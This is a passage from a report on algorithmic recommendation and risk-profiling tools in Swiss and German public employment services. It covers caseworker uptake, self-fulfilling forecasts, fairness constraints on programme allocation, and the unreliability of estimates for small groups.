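### What caseworkers did with the advice

Caseworkers had an hour's introduction and could then open the predictions online. They did so for only 37% of their clients, and 21 caseworkers never opened any. In Geneva, hardly anyone used the system, and offices also seem to have reassigned caseworkers after the draw, so Behncke and colleagues left Geneva out of most of the analysis.

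Within 90 days, 12% of clients had received the option the model ranked first, and 29% had received one of the green options. Both figures were the same whether or not the caseworker had access to the predictions.

In Bern, the model ranked "no programme" first for about 10% of clients, but about 65% of clients attended no programme. Caseworkers' choices there matched the recommendations in roughly 10% of cases, and would have matched in nearly 10% even if they had been unrelated to the recommendations.

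In Bern, the model ranked an internship or individual employment programme first for 29% of clients, but only about 2% went to one. Caseworkers could not all have followed this advice, because the rankings did not account for costs or the number of places, and the system had no rule for allocating places among clients.

Because caseworkers never opened most of the predictions, a change among the clients whose predictions they did open could have been hard to see. To estimate the effect of opening a prediction, the researchers used

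(agreement with access − agreement without access) / share of clients whose predictions caseworkers opened.

If opening a prediction had raised agreement by 10 percentage points, the two groups would have differed by 3.7 points, but they did not differ. This calculation assumes that access had no effect on clients whose predictions nobody opened, which seems reasonable. A few regional estimates differed from zero, some in the wrong direction, but with so many comparisons a few such results are likely by chance.

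The researchers found no clear effect on employment either, which is unsurprising because clients went to the same programmes they would have attended anyway.

The trial therefore tested whether caseworkers would adopt the system, and provides almost no evidence on whether its recommendations were good. Comparing clients who happened to receive the recommended programme with those who did not would not show this either, because of confounding. A fair test needs random assignment to cause many clients to follow the recommendations. Behncke and colleagues mention a pilot in Michigan that came closer, by comparing targeted referrals of welfare recipients with random ones. Targeting improved employment cost-effectively there, though they describe the pilot only briefly and do not specify what kind of model it used.

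### A risk model in Fribourg

The Fribourg trial concerned a risk model that predicted how many days a new jobseeker would stay unemployed. There are two accounts of the trial: Arni and Schiprowski (2015), in *Die Rolle von Erwartungshaltungen in der Stellensuche und der RAV-Beratung*, a German-language report for the Swiss authorities, and Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*.

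After the first full meeting with a client, the caseworker filled in a questionnaire on the client's motivation, health, wage expectations and similar matters, and estimated how long the client would be unemployed. The model combined these answers with administrative records to produce a forecast. A computer randomly determined whether the caseworker would see it, so each caseworker saw forecasts for about half of their clients. This design allows comparisons between clients of the same caseworker, but if caseworkers applied what they learned from some forecasts to their other clients, the trial would understate the effect. The 2005 team had avoided this risk.

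The screen showed the forecast in days, the jobseeker's risk group on a coloured "barometer" and the caseworker's own estimate. The canton presented the forecast to caseworkers as a second opinion that would help them notice people at risk of long unemployment and support them early. Jobseekers could refuse to take part, but almost none refused. The 2015 report's French summary refers to showing the forecast to jobseekers, but its German text and the 2026 paper describe showing it to caseworkers.

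The forecasts were very poor. The developers had only a few months to collect data, and about 90% of the people in their sample were still unemployed when they built the model. They filled in the missing durations using data on similar past clients. In the trial, the model explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. When the model predicted 100 more days for one person than for another, the actual difference averaged 4 days, compared with 33 days when caseworkers predicted the same gap.

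Arni and Körtner note that about 60% of forecasts still pointed caseworkers in the right direction, for example by being longer when the caseworker's estimate was too short. This is weaker evidence than it seems because caseworkers underestimated durations by 82 days on average. Even a model that gave everyone the same long forecast would often have pointed them in the right direction.

### More meetings for people with good forecasts

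The 2026 analysis covers 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. The table gives the estimated effect of showing the forecast, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Forecast of 90 days or less | 91–180 days | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second meeting within 30 days | +5.9 | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| Job within 3 months | +6.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Job within 12 months | +5.0 | +2.7 | −0.8 |

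People with short forecasts got more early meetings and found work sooner. The extra meetings were the opposite of what the canton wanted and went against Swiss guidelines, which recommend fewer meetings for people who are easy to place. Caseworkers did not noticeably change sanctions, programme assignments or the number of applications they required. There is no clear evidence that people with longer forecasts got fewer meetings as a result.

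The gain in employment may have been temporary. Arni and Körtner describe faster exits from unemployment at both three and twelve months, but the twelve-month difference between the short-forecast and middle groups could easily be due to chance. Across all jobseekers, the three-month gain was 1.5 points, which could also be due to chance. Earnings and returns to unemployment hardly changed over the following two years, so people do not seem to have found work sooner by taking worse jobs.

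The evidence on caseworkers' beliefs is less clear. Caseworkers were supposed to estimate the duration again about three months after the first meeting, but both estimates exist for only 37% of cases. Caseworkers revised their estimates whether or not they had seen a forecast, and those who had seen a short one lowered theirs somewhat more. Arni and Schiprowski found that caseworkers often filled in the second questionnaire when a client left the register, by which time they could have known the actual duration.

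Forecasts containing almost no information therefore changed who got attention and, apparently, who found work quickly. They were also partly self-fulfilling, because caseworkers did more for jobseekers with short forecasts. If a service retrained the model on these records, short forecasts would look more accurate than they had been.

### Why caseworkers reject or follow predictions

Arni and Körtner attribute the extra meetings to caseworkers' fear of blame. Swiss supervisors track how quickly clients leave unemployment, and most discuss the results with caseworkers. Without a forecast, a caseworker can explain a long spell of unemployment by saying the case was difficult. If the forecast was 80 days and the client is still unemployed after 150, the supervisor may ask what went wrong.

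In a simple version of their model, a caseworker expects a client to take b days to find work, and can reduce this to b(1 − e) through effort e. The supervisor expects the case to end within κp days, where p is the forecast and κ is the supervisor's leniency. To meet that target, the caseworker needs

e ≥ 1 − κp/b.

Suppose κ is 1 and the caseworker expects 100 days. Meeting a forecast of 80 days requires cutting that by 20%, while a forecast of 150 requires no cut. If the caseworker expects 300 days, meeting a forecast of 80 requires a 73% cut, and the caseworker may decide that trying is pointless. Effort should therefore rise most when both the forecast and the caseworker's own estimate are short. In the trial, showing caseworkers the forecast in that situation raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points.

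This fits the theory but does not confirm it, because nobody measured fear of blame or varied what supervisors could see. Caseworkers may simply prefer easy cases, although those who saw no forecast did not give more early meetings to people they expected to find work quickly. A forecast that someone would find work quickly might also have persuaded caseworkers that one more meeting would be enough to get that person a job. A trial that hid forecasts from randomly chosen supervisors could help separate these explanations.

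Fear of blame can also make people follow a system. Arni and Körtner cite Albright's research on bail, which found that judges followed recommendations partly because doing so protected them from blame if a defendant reoffended. By contrast, supervisors can use a forecast as a target.

In Fribourg, caseworkers often objected to how the model used information it already had, such as age. Their most common written comment was that it was too optimistic about people over 55. One caseworker, shown a forecast of 141 days for an unskilled man of 56, wrote the equivalent of "don't make me laugh". Caseworkers also reject predictions because they know things that the model does not, as the Flemish counsellors seemed to.

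Caseworkers called about two-thirds of the forecasts realistic. The share was over 90% when the forecast was within 15 days of their own estimate, but only about half when it was four to six months away. They seem to have judged forecasts largely by whether they agreed with them. If caseworkers accept only the forecasts they already agree with, the forecasts can't correct their mistakes. In Fribourg, though, their distrust was reasonable, because their estimates were better than the model's.

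Caseworkers also objected to the time the barometer took. In a survey answered by 74 of the 83 who used it, they estimated the extra work at about 11.5 minutes per client, and most thought this too much. It came on top of their existing record-keeping, and in half of cases they got no forecast in return. One remarked that all jobseekers are motivated at the first interview, and about 70% wanted to fill in the questionnaire later, when they knew the client better.

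Some resistance to these systems has little to do with their accuracy. According to Behncke and colleagues, Canada abandoned a system for recommending services before trying it in the field, partly because caseworkers feared for their jobs. Sirman-Winkler, Szafran and Wang (2024), in *Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services*, reviewed nine qualitative studies of European systems and found that the systems added administrative work and that their use depended heavily on whether caseworkers accepted them. Qualitative studies can identify such problems but cannot measure how common each one is.

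### Discretion or compliance

If caseworkers are free to ignore a good model, its benefit may disappear, as any benefit of the 2005 system did. If managers press them to comply, caseworkers may stop correcting its mistakes. Compliance means that similar clients get similar treatment across offices and caseworkers spend less time negotiating, but Behncke and colleagues warn that it can also demotivate caseworkers and waste what they know about their clients. Caseworkers may also stop checking a model's decisions without strict orders to follow them. Polish caseworkers rarely overrode their profiling system, and in Austria the courts had to consider how much human involvement the law requires.

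The value of overrides depends on which cases caseworkers override. In an invented example, a service has 100 clients and two programmes, and the model picks the better programme for 70 clients. In eight of the other 30 cases, the caseworker knows something that reveals the model's mistake.

| What caseworkers do | Clients in the better programme |
|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 70 |
| Override only the eight known mistakes | 78 |
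| Also override half of the other 92, with no better information | 54 |

In the last row, caseworkers correct 11 more mistakes by luck but undo 35 good recommendations. A service needs a way to encourage the eight useful overrides without encouraging the other 46.

Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers a bonus for following the recommendations during a pilot, but they did not test this. They accept that such payments might not suit a nationwide system. The bonus would make it possible to test the model, but it would also reward caseworkers for following advice they had good reason to think was wrong.

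Caseworkers in Fribourg largely refused to complete the questionnaire until supervisors made it almost compulsory. After further training, the completion rate reached about 90%, but caseworkers still did not use the forecasts as the canton had intended.

Another proposal is to require caseworkers to give written reasons when they override the model. Neither Swiss trial tested this, but the optional comments in Fribourg suggest one benefit. Caseworkers commented on only 213 of the 1,667 forecasts they rated, yet those comments revealed a recurring complaint about older clients that the developers could investigate. But a busy caseworker can avoid writing reasons by accepting a bad recommendation. A service could reduce this temptation by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, including those where the caseworker follows the model. It could also introduce the requirement in randomly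 chosen offices first, to find out whether it prevents mainly careless overrides or also discourages justified ones.

Telling caseworkers how certain a prediction is may not help. In 2005, the researchers randomly varied the strictness of the statistical test behind the green and red markings, and caseworkers' behaviour did not change. Arni and Schiprowski recommend first settling more basic questions, such as whom the forecasts are meant to help and what a caseworker should do differently after seeing one. Their survey suggested that caseworkers would welcome a more accurate tool. If fear of blame did cause the extra meetings in Fribourg, managers would also need to keep forecasts out of performance reviews. Otherwise, caseworkers using a more accurate risk model could still shift help towards the people who need it least.

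## Switzerland: unequal treatment by gender and nationality in simulated rules

An allocation rule could send women and men, or Swiss and foreign jobseekers, to different programmes even if caseworkers followed it. In one simulation on Swiss records, removing gender and nationality from the rule left large differences in access to programmes and widened them for some outcomes. In another, making a risk model treat women and men more alike left a wider gap in long-term unemployment.

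### Swiss jobseekers in 2003

Much of this work uses one public dataset of 100,120 people aged 24 to 55 who were registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter used it in their study of job-search courses. The dataset records people's characteristics, employment histories, the programmes they attended and details of their caseworkers. The simulations below cover only the German-speaking cantons and exclude people who found work before a programme could have begun, which leaves about 64,000 people.

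*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) gives the following breakdown by the first programme people attended.

| Programme | People | Women | Non-citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47,631 | 44% | 37% |
| Job-search course | 11,610 | 44% | 33% |
| Language course | 1,504 | 55% | 66% |
| Personality course | 1,177 | 36% | 27% |
| Computer course | 905 | 60% | 21% |
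| Vocational training | 858 | 33% | 30% |
| Employment programme | 611 | 41% | 38% |

Hardly any jobseekers got the courses that seem to have worked best. Zezulka and Genin estimate that computer courses and vocational training each cut the risk of staying unemployed for a year by about 11 percentage points on average, while job-search courses, which were far more common, raised it by about 3 points. Like the other Swiss estimates, these assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both which courses people got and whether they stayed unemployed.

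Long-term unemployment was also unequal. It affected 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men, and 51.5% of non-citizens and 35.7% of citizens.

### Equal access and equal outcomes

A rule gives equal access if assignment to programmes is statistically independent of sensitive attributes, such as gender or nationality, that should not affect decisions. This means that the probability of being assigned to each programme d, P(D = d | S = s), is the same for every group s, where D is the assigned programme and S is the sensitive attribute. Computer scientists call this action fairness. Equal outcomes, or value fairness, instead requires that results after assignment be distributed fairly.

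An invented example shows how a rule can meet one standard and fail the other. A service has 100 places on a course that raises anyone's chance of finding work by 20 percentage points. Without the course, 40 of its 100 foreign clients and 60 of its 100 Swiss clients would find work.

| Who gets the places | Foreign clients who find work | Swiss clients who find work |
|---|---|---|
| 50 foreign and 50 Swiss clients | 50 | 70 |
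| All 100 foreign clients | 60 | 60 |

The first rule gives equal access but leaves the gap at 20 people. The second closes the gap by giving Swiss clients no access. Under both rules 120 people find work, so the policy value is the same and doesn't show which rule is better.

Each standard can also lead to absurd decisions. A service could equalise outcomes by sending the better-off group on a course that harms them. Equal access to local-language lessons would put native speakers in a class they don't need.

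In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner, Mareckova and Muny chose equal access. They argue that it suits programmes whose effects go in the same direction for every group, even if some groups gain more. They also cite the Swiss constitution's ban on discrimination and the economics ministry's commitment to equal opportunities for women and men and for Swiss and foreign jobseekers.

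### What happens when the rule ignores gender and nationality

Bearth and colleagues used an effect model, a causal forest that predicted how many of the 31 months after a programme's start each person would spend in work under each option, including no programme. They then built policy trees with three levels of questions about age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree. One version could also use gender and nationality. They tested the resulting rules on held-out data.

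To measure inequality of access, they compared four groups (Swiss women, Swiss men, foreign women and foreign men) using a statistic called Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (N(C − 1))).

Here χ² measures how far the assignments depart from those expected if group and programme were unrelated. N is the number of people, and C is the number of groups or the number of programmes, whichever is smaller. V is 0 if assignment is unrelated to group and 1 if the relationship is as strong as possible. With two programmes and two groups of equal size, V would be 0.25 if, for example, 30% of one group and 10% of the other were assigned to vocational training.

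| Rule | Months in work, out of 31 | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual assignments | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Tree using gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree without gender and nationality | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree adjusted for equal access | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Black-box rule | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Black-box rule adjusted for equal access | 18.15 | 0.028 |

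The caseworkers' lower V is not directly comparable with the adjusted tree's because the divisor, C − 1, differs. It is 1 for the tree, which uses two programmes, and 3 for the caseworkers, who used six options for four groups. With the tree's divisor, the caseworkers' V would be about 0.11.

Deleting gender and nationality reduced V from 0.459 to 0.266, which is still a strong association. Earnings, age and degrees differ between the four groups, so a question about earnings also partly sorts people by gender and nationality. Deleting such stand-ins, known as proxies, would leave the tree with little to use, since many characteristics in employment records are related to gender or nationality.

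For other outcomes, removing gender and nationality made access less equal. When the analysts counted only months in work during the second year, V rose from 0.263 with them to 0.379 without them. For the last twelve months of data, it rose from 0.252 to 0.354.

This can happen because a tree that includes gender can set different income limits for women and men. Suppose vocational training works best for women who earned under 30,000 francs and men who earned under 50,000, and 40% of each group fall below their own limit. A tree that uses gender would send 40% of each group to vocational training. Without gender, the tree would have to apply the same limit to everyone, and a limit of 40,000 francs might cover 65% of women and 25% of men.

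### Adjusting characteristics within groups

Bearth and colleagues' solution is to compare people with others in their own group. Suppose a foreign woman earned 32,000 francs, more than 60% of foreign women, and a Swiss man earned 58,000, more than 60% of Swiss men. If 60% of all jobseekers earned less than 47,000, the method records both as having earned 47,000. In symbols, the adjusted value of a characteristic A is

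Ã = F_A⁻¹(F_{A|S}(A, S)).

F_{A|S} turns the person's earnings into a rank within their group, and F_A⁻¹ turns that rank into the earnings of someone with the same rank in the whole population. Adjusted earnings then have the same distribution in every group, so a tree that uses only adjusted earnings must assign the same share of every group to a given course.

But nobody earned the adjusted amount, so a caseworker could not explain the rule to a client. The analysts therefore convert the cut-offs back into actual earnings. "Adjusted earnings below 47,000" becomes "earnings below 32,000" for a foreign woman and "earnings below 58,000" for a Swiss man.

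Each group has its own decision tree. The trees generally assign jobseekers under 31 to a computer course. They assign older jobseekers to the same course if their past earnings were above their group's cut-off, and to vocational training otherwise. The age cut-offs are similar across groups, but the earnings and degree cut-offs differ considerably, most of all between Swiss men and foreign women.

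This rule makes access more equal by openly using gender and nationality, so a man and a woman of the same age, with the same earnings and qualifications, can get different courses. The tree that ignored gender produced less equal access, but people who think fairness means ignoring gender will still object to this rule.

Characteristics with few possible values also require a lottery. Suppose a tree splits each group at its 40th percentile for qualifications. If 50 of 100 foreign women have no degree, 40 of them go one way and the other ten join the women with degrees. If only 30 of 100 Swiss men have no degree, all 30 go the first way, along with ten of the 70 who have one. In both cases, the rule picks the ten at random. A caseworker can read the rule, but if it assigns two identical clients to different courses, the only reason the caseworker can give them is the random draw.

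The adjustment also treats each characteristic separately, so combinations can still reveal a person's group. For example, half the women might be older with low earnings and half younger with high earnings, while half the men are older with high earnings and half younger with low earnings. Age and earnings would then each have the same distribution among women and men, but a rule that sends older people with low earnings to vocational training would select half the women and none of the men.

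This may be why some inequality remained. In the readable tree, adjusting the characteristics alone reduced V from 0.266 to 0.087. Also adjusting the forest's predictions in the same way reduced it to 0.077, while adjusting only the predictions reduced it only slightly, to 0.248. The method worked better on the later outcomes, for which V fell to 0.016 in the second year and 0.029 in the last twelve months.

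### Is equal access cheap?

Bearth and colleagues conclude that equal access reduces time in work very little. Replacing the tree that uses gender and nationality with the adjusted tree reduces it by 0.03 months, or less than a day, over 31 months.

However, equal access could never have lowered the best tree's result by more than about one day. Sending everyone on a computer course is perfectly equal and already gives 17.87 months, only about a day less than that tree. Almost 99% of the tree's improvement over the caseworkers' assignments comes from giving everybody a useful course, and about 1% from choosing between courses.

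The simulation also assumes unlimited places. Each rule assigns every jobseeker to a programme, although only 25.5% had one in 2003. The adjusted tree would send 81% of jobseekers on a computer course, compared with 1.4% in 2003. The analysts left out budgets and capacity to isolate the effects of fairness and readability, but equal access is harder to provide when places are limited.

Suppose a course adds four months of work for each of 100 women and one month for each of 100 men. With 200 places, everyone can attend, so access is equal and the course adds 500 months in total. With 50 places, giving them all to women adds 200 months, while splitting them equally between women and men adds 125, which is more than a third less. We can therefore infer little from the Swiss result about a service that must turn people away.

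*From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation that did limit the places, using newer records of people who became unemployed in 2014 and early 2015. When each programme stayed at its actual size, policy trees did not improve on the caseworkers' assignments. Enlarging the most effective programme, a temporary wage subsidy, could add up to half a month of work in the third year. In both studies, most of the benefit came from offering more places on a good programme. Average effects differed between the studies, and training courses, including computer courses, had no significant effect in the newer data.

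The black-box rule has a larger advantage, about nine more days of work than giving everyone a computer course, and its adjusted version keeps most of it. But the evaluation apparently uses the forest's own predictions for the held-out people rather than their actual outcomes. If so, some of the nine days may come from picking options whose effects the forest overestimated, the problem described for Flanders.

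### Who gains and who loses

Even when the average loss is small, the changes for individuals can be larger. Bearth and colleagues compared the adjusted tree with the one that ignored gender and nationality and grouped people by how much their predicted time in work changed.

| Group | People | Average change in months of work | Average age | Average past earnings (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
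| Large loss | 185 | −2.16 | 42 | 25,671 |
| Moderate loss | 392 | −1.00 | 42 | 27,756 |
| No change | 10,688 | 0 | 36 | 43,965 |
| Moderate gain | 399 | +0.93 | 42 | 27,246 |
| Large gain | 196 | +1.97 | 43 | 28,049 |

About 5% of people lost roughly 790 months of work in total and another 5% gained about 760, so the average barely changed. Both groups were older than the rest and had earned much less. Women made up 43% of those whose prospects did not change, but between 52% and 58% of each of the other four groups.

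Equal access therefore mostly moved opportunities from some low earners to others. Bearth and colleagues present this as reassuring because the adjustment did not shift help between people with weak and strong ties to the labour market. But it also means that the people who lost out were among those least able to bear it. Bearth and colleagues also describe the affected people as less qualified, but 62% of those with large losses had a degree, compared with 58% of those whose prospects did not change.

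Who gains from the adjustment depends on which rule it is compared with. Nobody could gain relative to the black-box rule, because that rule already gives each person the option with the best predicted outcome.

### Equal risk scores and the gender gap

Zezulka and Genin tested how fairness constraints on a risk model affect results, which can be unequal even when access is equal. They trained a risk model on half of the 2003 data to predict who would be unemployed for a year, then simulated assignments for the 32,148 people in the other half.

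Each simulated rule ranked people by a risk model's score and gave them places in that order until the programmes were full. In the Flemish-style version, people with the highest risk came first. Each person got either a random available programme or, in the better-informed version, the one that an effect model predicted would work best for them.

The model's scores were higher for women, who were in fact more likely to stay unemployed. Zezulka and Genin built two constrained versions. The statistical parity version had to label similar shares of women and men high-risk. The equal opportunity version had to do so only among people who became long-term unemployed. In that group, the unconstrained model labeled a larger share of women than men high-risk, with a gap of 17 percentage points. The equal opportunity constraint cut the gap to about 4 points.

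The table shows the long-term unemployment that followed when the highest risks came first and everyone got the best available programme.

| Risk model | Places | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual assignments) | As in 2003 | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Unconstrained | As in 2003 | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Equal opportunity | As in 2003 | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Unconstrained | Five times as many | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
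| Equal opportunity | Five times as many | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The constraint lowered women's scores relative to men's, which moved them back in the queue. Women and men then got similar numbers of places on the effective courses, so both benefited but the gap between them remained. Without the constraint, women got more of those places because they were at greater risk, and the gap narrowed. The statistical parity constraint had a similar effect, leaving a gap of 3.9 points with the original number of places and 2.6 points with five times as many.

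Whether the constraint made inequality worse depends on the comparison. With the original number of places, the gap grew from 3.9 to 4.1 points. That is a difference of about 30 women in the simulation, and Zezulka and Genin did not account for uncertainty in their estimates. There is stronger evidence that the constraint kept the gap from narrowing, especially when more places were available. Women were still better off under the constrained model than under the caseworkers' assignments.

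Zezulka and Genin also write that the constraints undermine efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall, but their results do not show this when everyone gets the best available programme. In that case, the constraints mainly changed who was unemployed. The overall rate was 38.6% with and without them at the original capacity, and about 34.5% either way with five times as many places.

The choice of programme mattered more for overall long-term unemployment. Giving people the programme with the best predicted effect, rather than a random one, reduced it by about 1.5 percentage points, or 3.7 points with five times as many places. These gains are probably too high, because the simulation used the same estimates to assign programmes and to measure the results. The larger figure also assumes that programmes would work as well with five times as many participants.

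Zezulka and Genin compared this queue with a version of Austria's plan that put people at medium risk first. Overall long-term unemployment was the same, but the gender gap was slightly wider, at 3.4 points instead of 3.2. They found no gain in efficiency from withholding training from people at the highest risk.

### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

An employment service concerned about unequal results could account for them directly in its allocation rule. According to Bearth and colleagues, Körtner and Bach (2023) did this with the Swiss data by including a decision-maker's aversion to inequality in the optimisation.

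A simple way to express such aversion is to maximise the average of √Y instead of Y, where Y is months in work. Suppose one person would work four months without a course and six with it, and another would work 16 months without it and 19 with it. Maximising average months gives the place to the second person, who gains three months rather than two. Maximising the average square root gives it to the first person, whose gain is √6 − √4 ≈ 0.45, compared with √19 − √16 ≈ 0.36 for the second.

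This approach needs no list of sensitive attributes, since people with poor prospects get more weight whatever their gender or nationality. It could still leave a gap between women and men. It also requires predicting how each person would do with and without help, and an error in either prediction can mean the wrong person gets the place. Someone must decide how much inequality matters. With a weaker aversion to inequality than the square root implies, the second person would keep the place.

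Zezulka and Genin see Körtner and Bach's work as a reason to abandon risk scores, which they call "an unnecessary detour". An employment service could instead choose the distribution of results it wants and look for the rule that comes closest to producing it. The service would then have to state its view of inequality, which stays implicit when it ranks jobseekers by risk.

### Discrimination inside a predicted effect

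Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*, argue that analysts should usually leave effect estimates unadjusted. If a linguistic minority gains little from a course because the teacher speaks a language they don't understand, making the estimates equal would hide a problem the service needs to know about.

But a rule that ranks people by estimated gain excludes the minority because of the same low estimate, as could happen with counselling in Flanders. Rehill and Biddle therefore support fairness constraints when a model makes the decision, but not when it only informs someone. Bearth and colleagues' method partly follows this division, because the forest uses gender and nationality to estimate effects and the analysts adjust for them afterwards.

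In an employment service, informing a decision is hard to separate from making it. Rehill and Biddle accept that people may defer to an estimate so much that the model in effect decides. They wrote about possible harms, because they knew of no government that had let effect estimates determine decisions.

A predicted effect can also be low because employers discriminate. Suppose a course raises the number of suitable jobs a person can apply for from five to ten, and each application has a chance p of success. The chance of getting at least one job then rises by

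(1 − p)⁵ − (1 − p)¹⁰.

If p is 5% for Swiss applicants, their gain is 17.5 percentage points. If employers discriminate and p is 2% for foreign applicants, their gain is 8.7 points. The course taught both groups equally well, but a service that ranks people by gain would favour the Swiss. Even a perfect lottery would not remove this difference, because the course actually leads to fewer jobs for foreign applicants in that labour market.

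Discrimination can also have the opposite effect on the ranking. If p were 30% for Swiss applicants and 5% for foreign ones, Swiss applicants would gain only 14 percentage points, because 83% of them would find work even without the course. Analysts therefore cannot tell from the size of a predicted effect whether employers have treated a group fairly.

Differences in training can look like differences between people. Rehill and Biddle give the example of a vocational programme in which men mostly train for trades and women for lower-paid service jobs. An effect model that treats this as one programme would estimate smaller gains for women, but the reason may just be that their courses were worse. The remedy would be to let women train for the trades, but a rule based on the estimate might exclude them from vocational training altogether.

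One disadvantage can also limit how much a person gains from help with another. In a study from Niger that Rehill and Biddle cite, cash transfers did more good when people received them by mobile phone. People already isolated by a lack of mobile coverage would presumably have gained less. If predicted gain decided who got help, their isolation would count against them.

### Recent findings on origin and language

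In the newer Swiss data, ranking jobseekers by how much they would gain from a programme would tend to favour some disadvantaged groups. Among Swiss citizens and permanent residents, Mascolo and colleagues found that programmes worked best for people from outside Switzerland and the EU. People with less education also benefited from the temporary wage subsidy, which tops up the pay of jobseekers who take a temporary job that pays less than their unemployment benefit.

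*Evaluating Program Sequences with Double Machine Learning* (Muny, 2025) examined what happens when caseworkers can change or extend a programme after the first period. The wage subsidy was again the most effective on average, even after accounting for its longer duration. People with limited language skills gained more from the subsidy than from extended training courses.

Recent migrants with poor Dutch gained more than others from training in Flanders, but the Swiss results suggest that a service shouldn't assume a course is the best option for people with weak language skills. A temporary job may let them show employers what they can do, or give them practice in the language, though neither study tested these explanations.

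### Less reliable estimates for small groups

An effect model may fail to detect a group's large gain from a programme if few of its members have attended. In the 2003 sample, about 190 of the 905 people in computer courses (21%) were non-citizens. Bearth and colleagues trained their forest on 40% of the records, which would include about 76 of these non-citizens.

The standard error of a simple share is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 30% of those 76 people became long-term unemployed, the standard error would be 5.3 percentage points, and the 95% range would extend about ten points either side. For the roughly 290 citizens, it would extend about five points. The average effect of the courses on long-term unemployment was only about 11 points, and the forest further divides these people by age, earnings and other characteristics.

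A forest may keep small groups together with larger ones. A foreign woman's predicted effect then depends mostly on how Swiss participants fared, and may not reflect a need that they did not share. If the forest does separate her group, the estimate for that group may be mostly noise.

Noisy estimates can exclude people from a programme even when it helps everyone equally. Suppose a course cuts the risk of long-term unemployment by ten percentage points in every group, and a service offers it only to groups with a predicted reduction of more than five points. The chance of wrongly excluding a large group is below 1% if its estimate has a standard error of two points, but about 16% for a small group with a standard error of five points.

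Knaus evaluated several Swiss programmes and found that individual estimates "can become unstable". The usual margins of error may also be too narrow. Rehill and Biddle point out that a causal forest first uses other models to adjust for confounding, and that its reported uncertainty leaves out the errors in those models. A service could therefore refuse someone a place because of a difference the data do not support.

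Recent immigrants' short Swiss records pose a further problem, so Mascolo and colleagues analysed 34,229 people with temporary residence permits separately. Only a quarter of them had earnings records from before 2006. Caseworkers may have considered jobs abroad that are missing from the data, so the estimates could be confounded even with a large sample.

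## Germany and France: predicted effects that fail in a new market or at larger scale

The Flemish and Swiss simulations tested each allocation rule on people who had lost their jobs at about the same time as the people whose records were used to create it. A public employment service would use the rule later, perhaps in a recession or with many more programme places. The predicted effects could then be wrong, even if they were right when analysts estimated them. German records suggest that some people's gains depend on the local labour market, and an experiment in 235 French areas suggests that participants gained jobs partly at the expense of other jobseekers.

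### Three German programmes in 2010

*Active Labour Market Policies for the Long-Term Unemployed* (Goller, Harrer and colleagues, 2021) covers 302,626 people aged 25 to 54 who were unemployed and receiving means-tested benefits in Germany at the end of 2009. On average, four to six years had passed since their last job. *Labour Economics* published a revised version in 2025, but the figures below come from the 2021 paper.

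About 49,000 of these people began one of three programmes in the first three months of 2010. The analysts used an effect model, the same modified causal forest as in the Flemish study, to estimate how many days of regular, unsubsidised work each programme added over three years.

| Programme | Content | Participants | Extra days, women | Extra days, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job training | Choosing vacancies, writing applications and CVs | 21,679 | 26 | 36 |
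| Reducing impediments | Working on personal obstacles, such as knowing little about possible occupations | 15,399 | 37 | 35 |
| Placement service | A private agency looks for a job or vocational training | 12,088 | 54 | 45 |

Without a programme, women would have worked about 138 days in those three years and men about 181, so the gains are large in relative terms. The programmes had almost no lock-in effect, probably because most lasted less than three months and participants had poor job prospects anyway.

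As in Flanders, the estimates assume no unrecorded confounding, and in-firm training failed the placebo test. Men who took it in 2010 had already worked 15 more days in 2008 than comparable men who did not. Employers help choose these trainees and may pick people they would have hired anyway, so the analysts excluded the programme.

They then simulated different ways of assigning people to the other three.

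| Allocation | Average days in work over three years |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual assignments | 171.25 |
| Random assignment | 171.26 |
| Priority to those longest out of work | 172.03 |
| Policy tree with four levels | 174.40 |
| Best predicted use of the existing places | 178.16 |
| Best predicted programme for everyone, with no limit on places | 222.39 |

Caseworkers did no better than a lottery at raising days in work, though they may have had other aims, such as giving everyone a turn. Giving priority to those longest out of work achieved only about a tenth of the gain from the best use of existing places. The policy tree achieved less than half of that gain, a much smaller share than in Flanders.

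Even the best use of existing places would add only seven days per person, partly because about 84% of the sample would still get no programme. The true figure is probably lower, because a rule that picks the highest predictions will also pick some noise. For five of the six combinations of programme and gender, the predicted effects varied less from person to person than their average margin of error (one standard error), so much of the apparent variation could be noise.

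### Women gained more where unemployment was lower

Women gained more from job training and the placement service in districts with low unemployment, and more in western Germany than in the east. Differences this large between districts would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Average district unemployment was 9.6% among the women with the largest predicted gains and 11.3% among those with the smallest. Men's gains hardly varied with local conditions, and neither did women's gains from the programme for reducing impediments.

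A placement agency needs vacancies to fill, which may explain part of the pattern. Goller and colleagues also point out that demand for workers grew especially fast in healthcare and hospitality between 2010 and 2013, and that more women than men in the sample had worked in sectors like these.

However, this compares different districts at one time, so it does not show how women's gains change when unemployment changes in their own district. Western Germany had less childcare and more conservative attitudes to working mothers, so more women there may have been able to work but not looking very hard. Women also gained more in job centres that imposed more benefit sanctions. Any of these differences could explain why gains were larger where unemployment was low.

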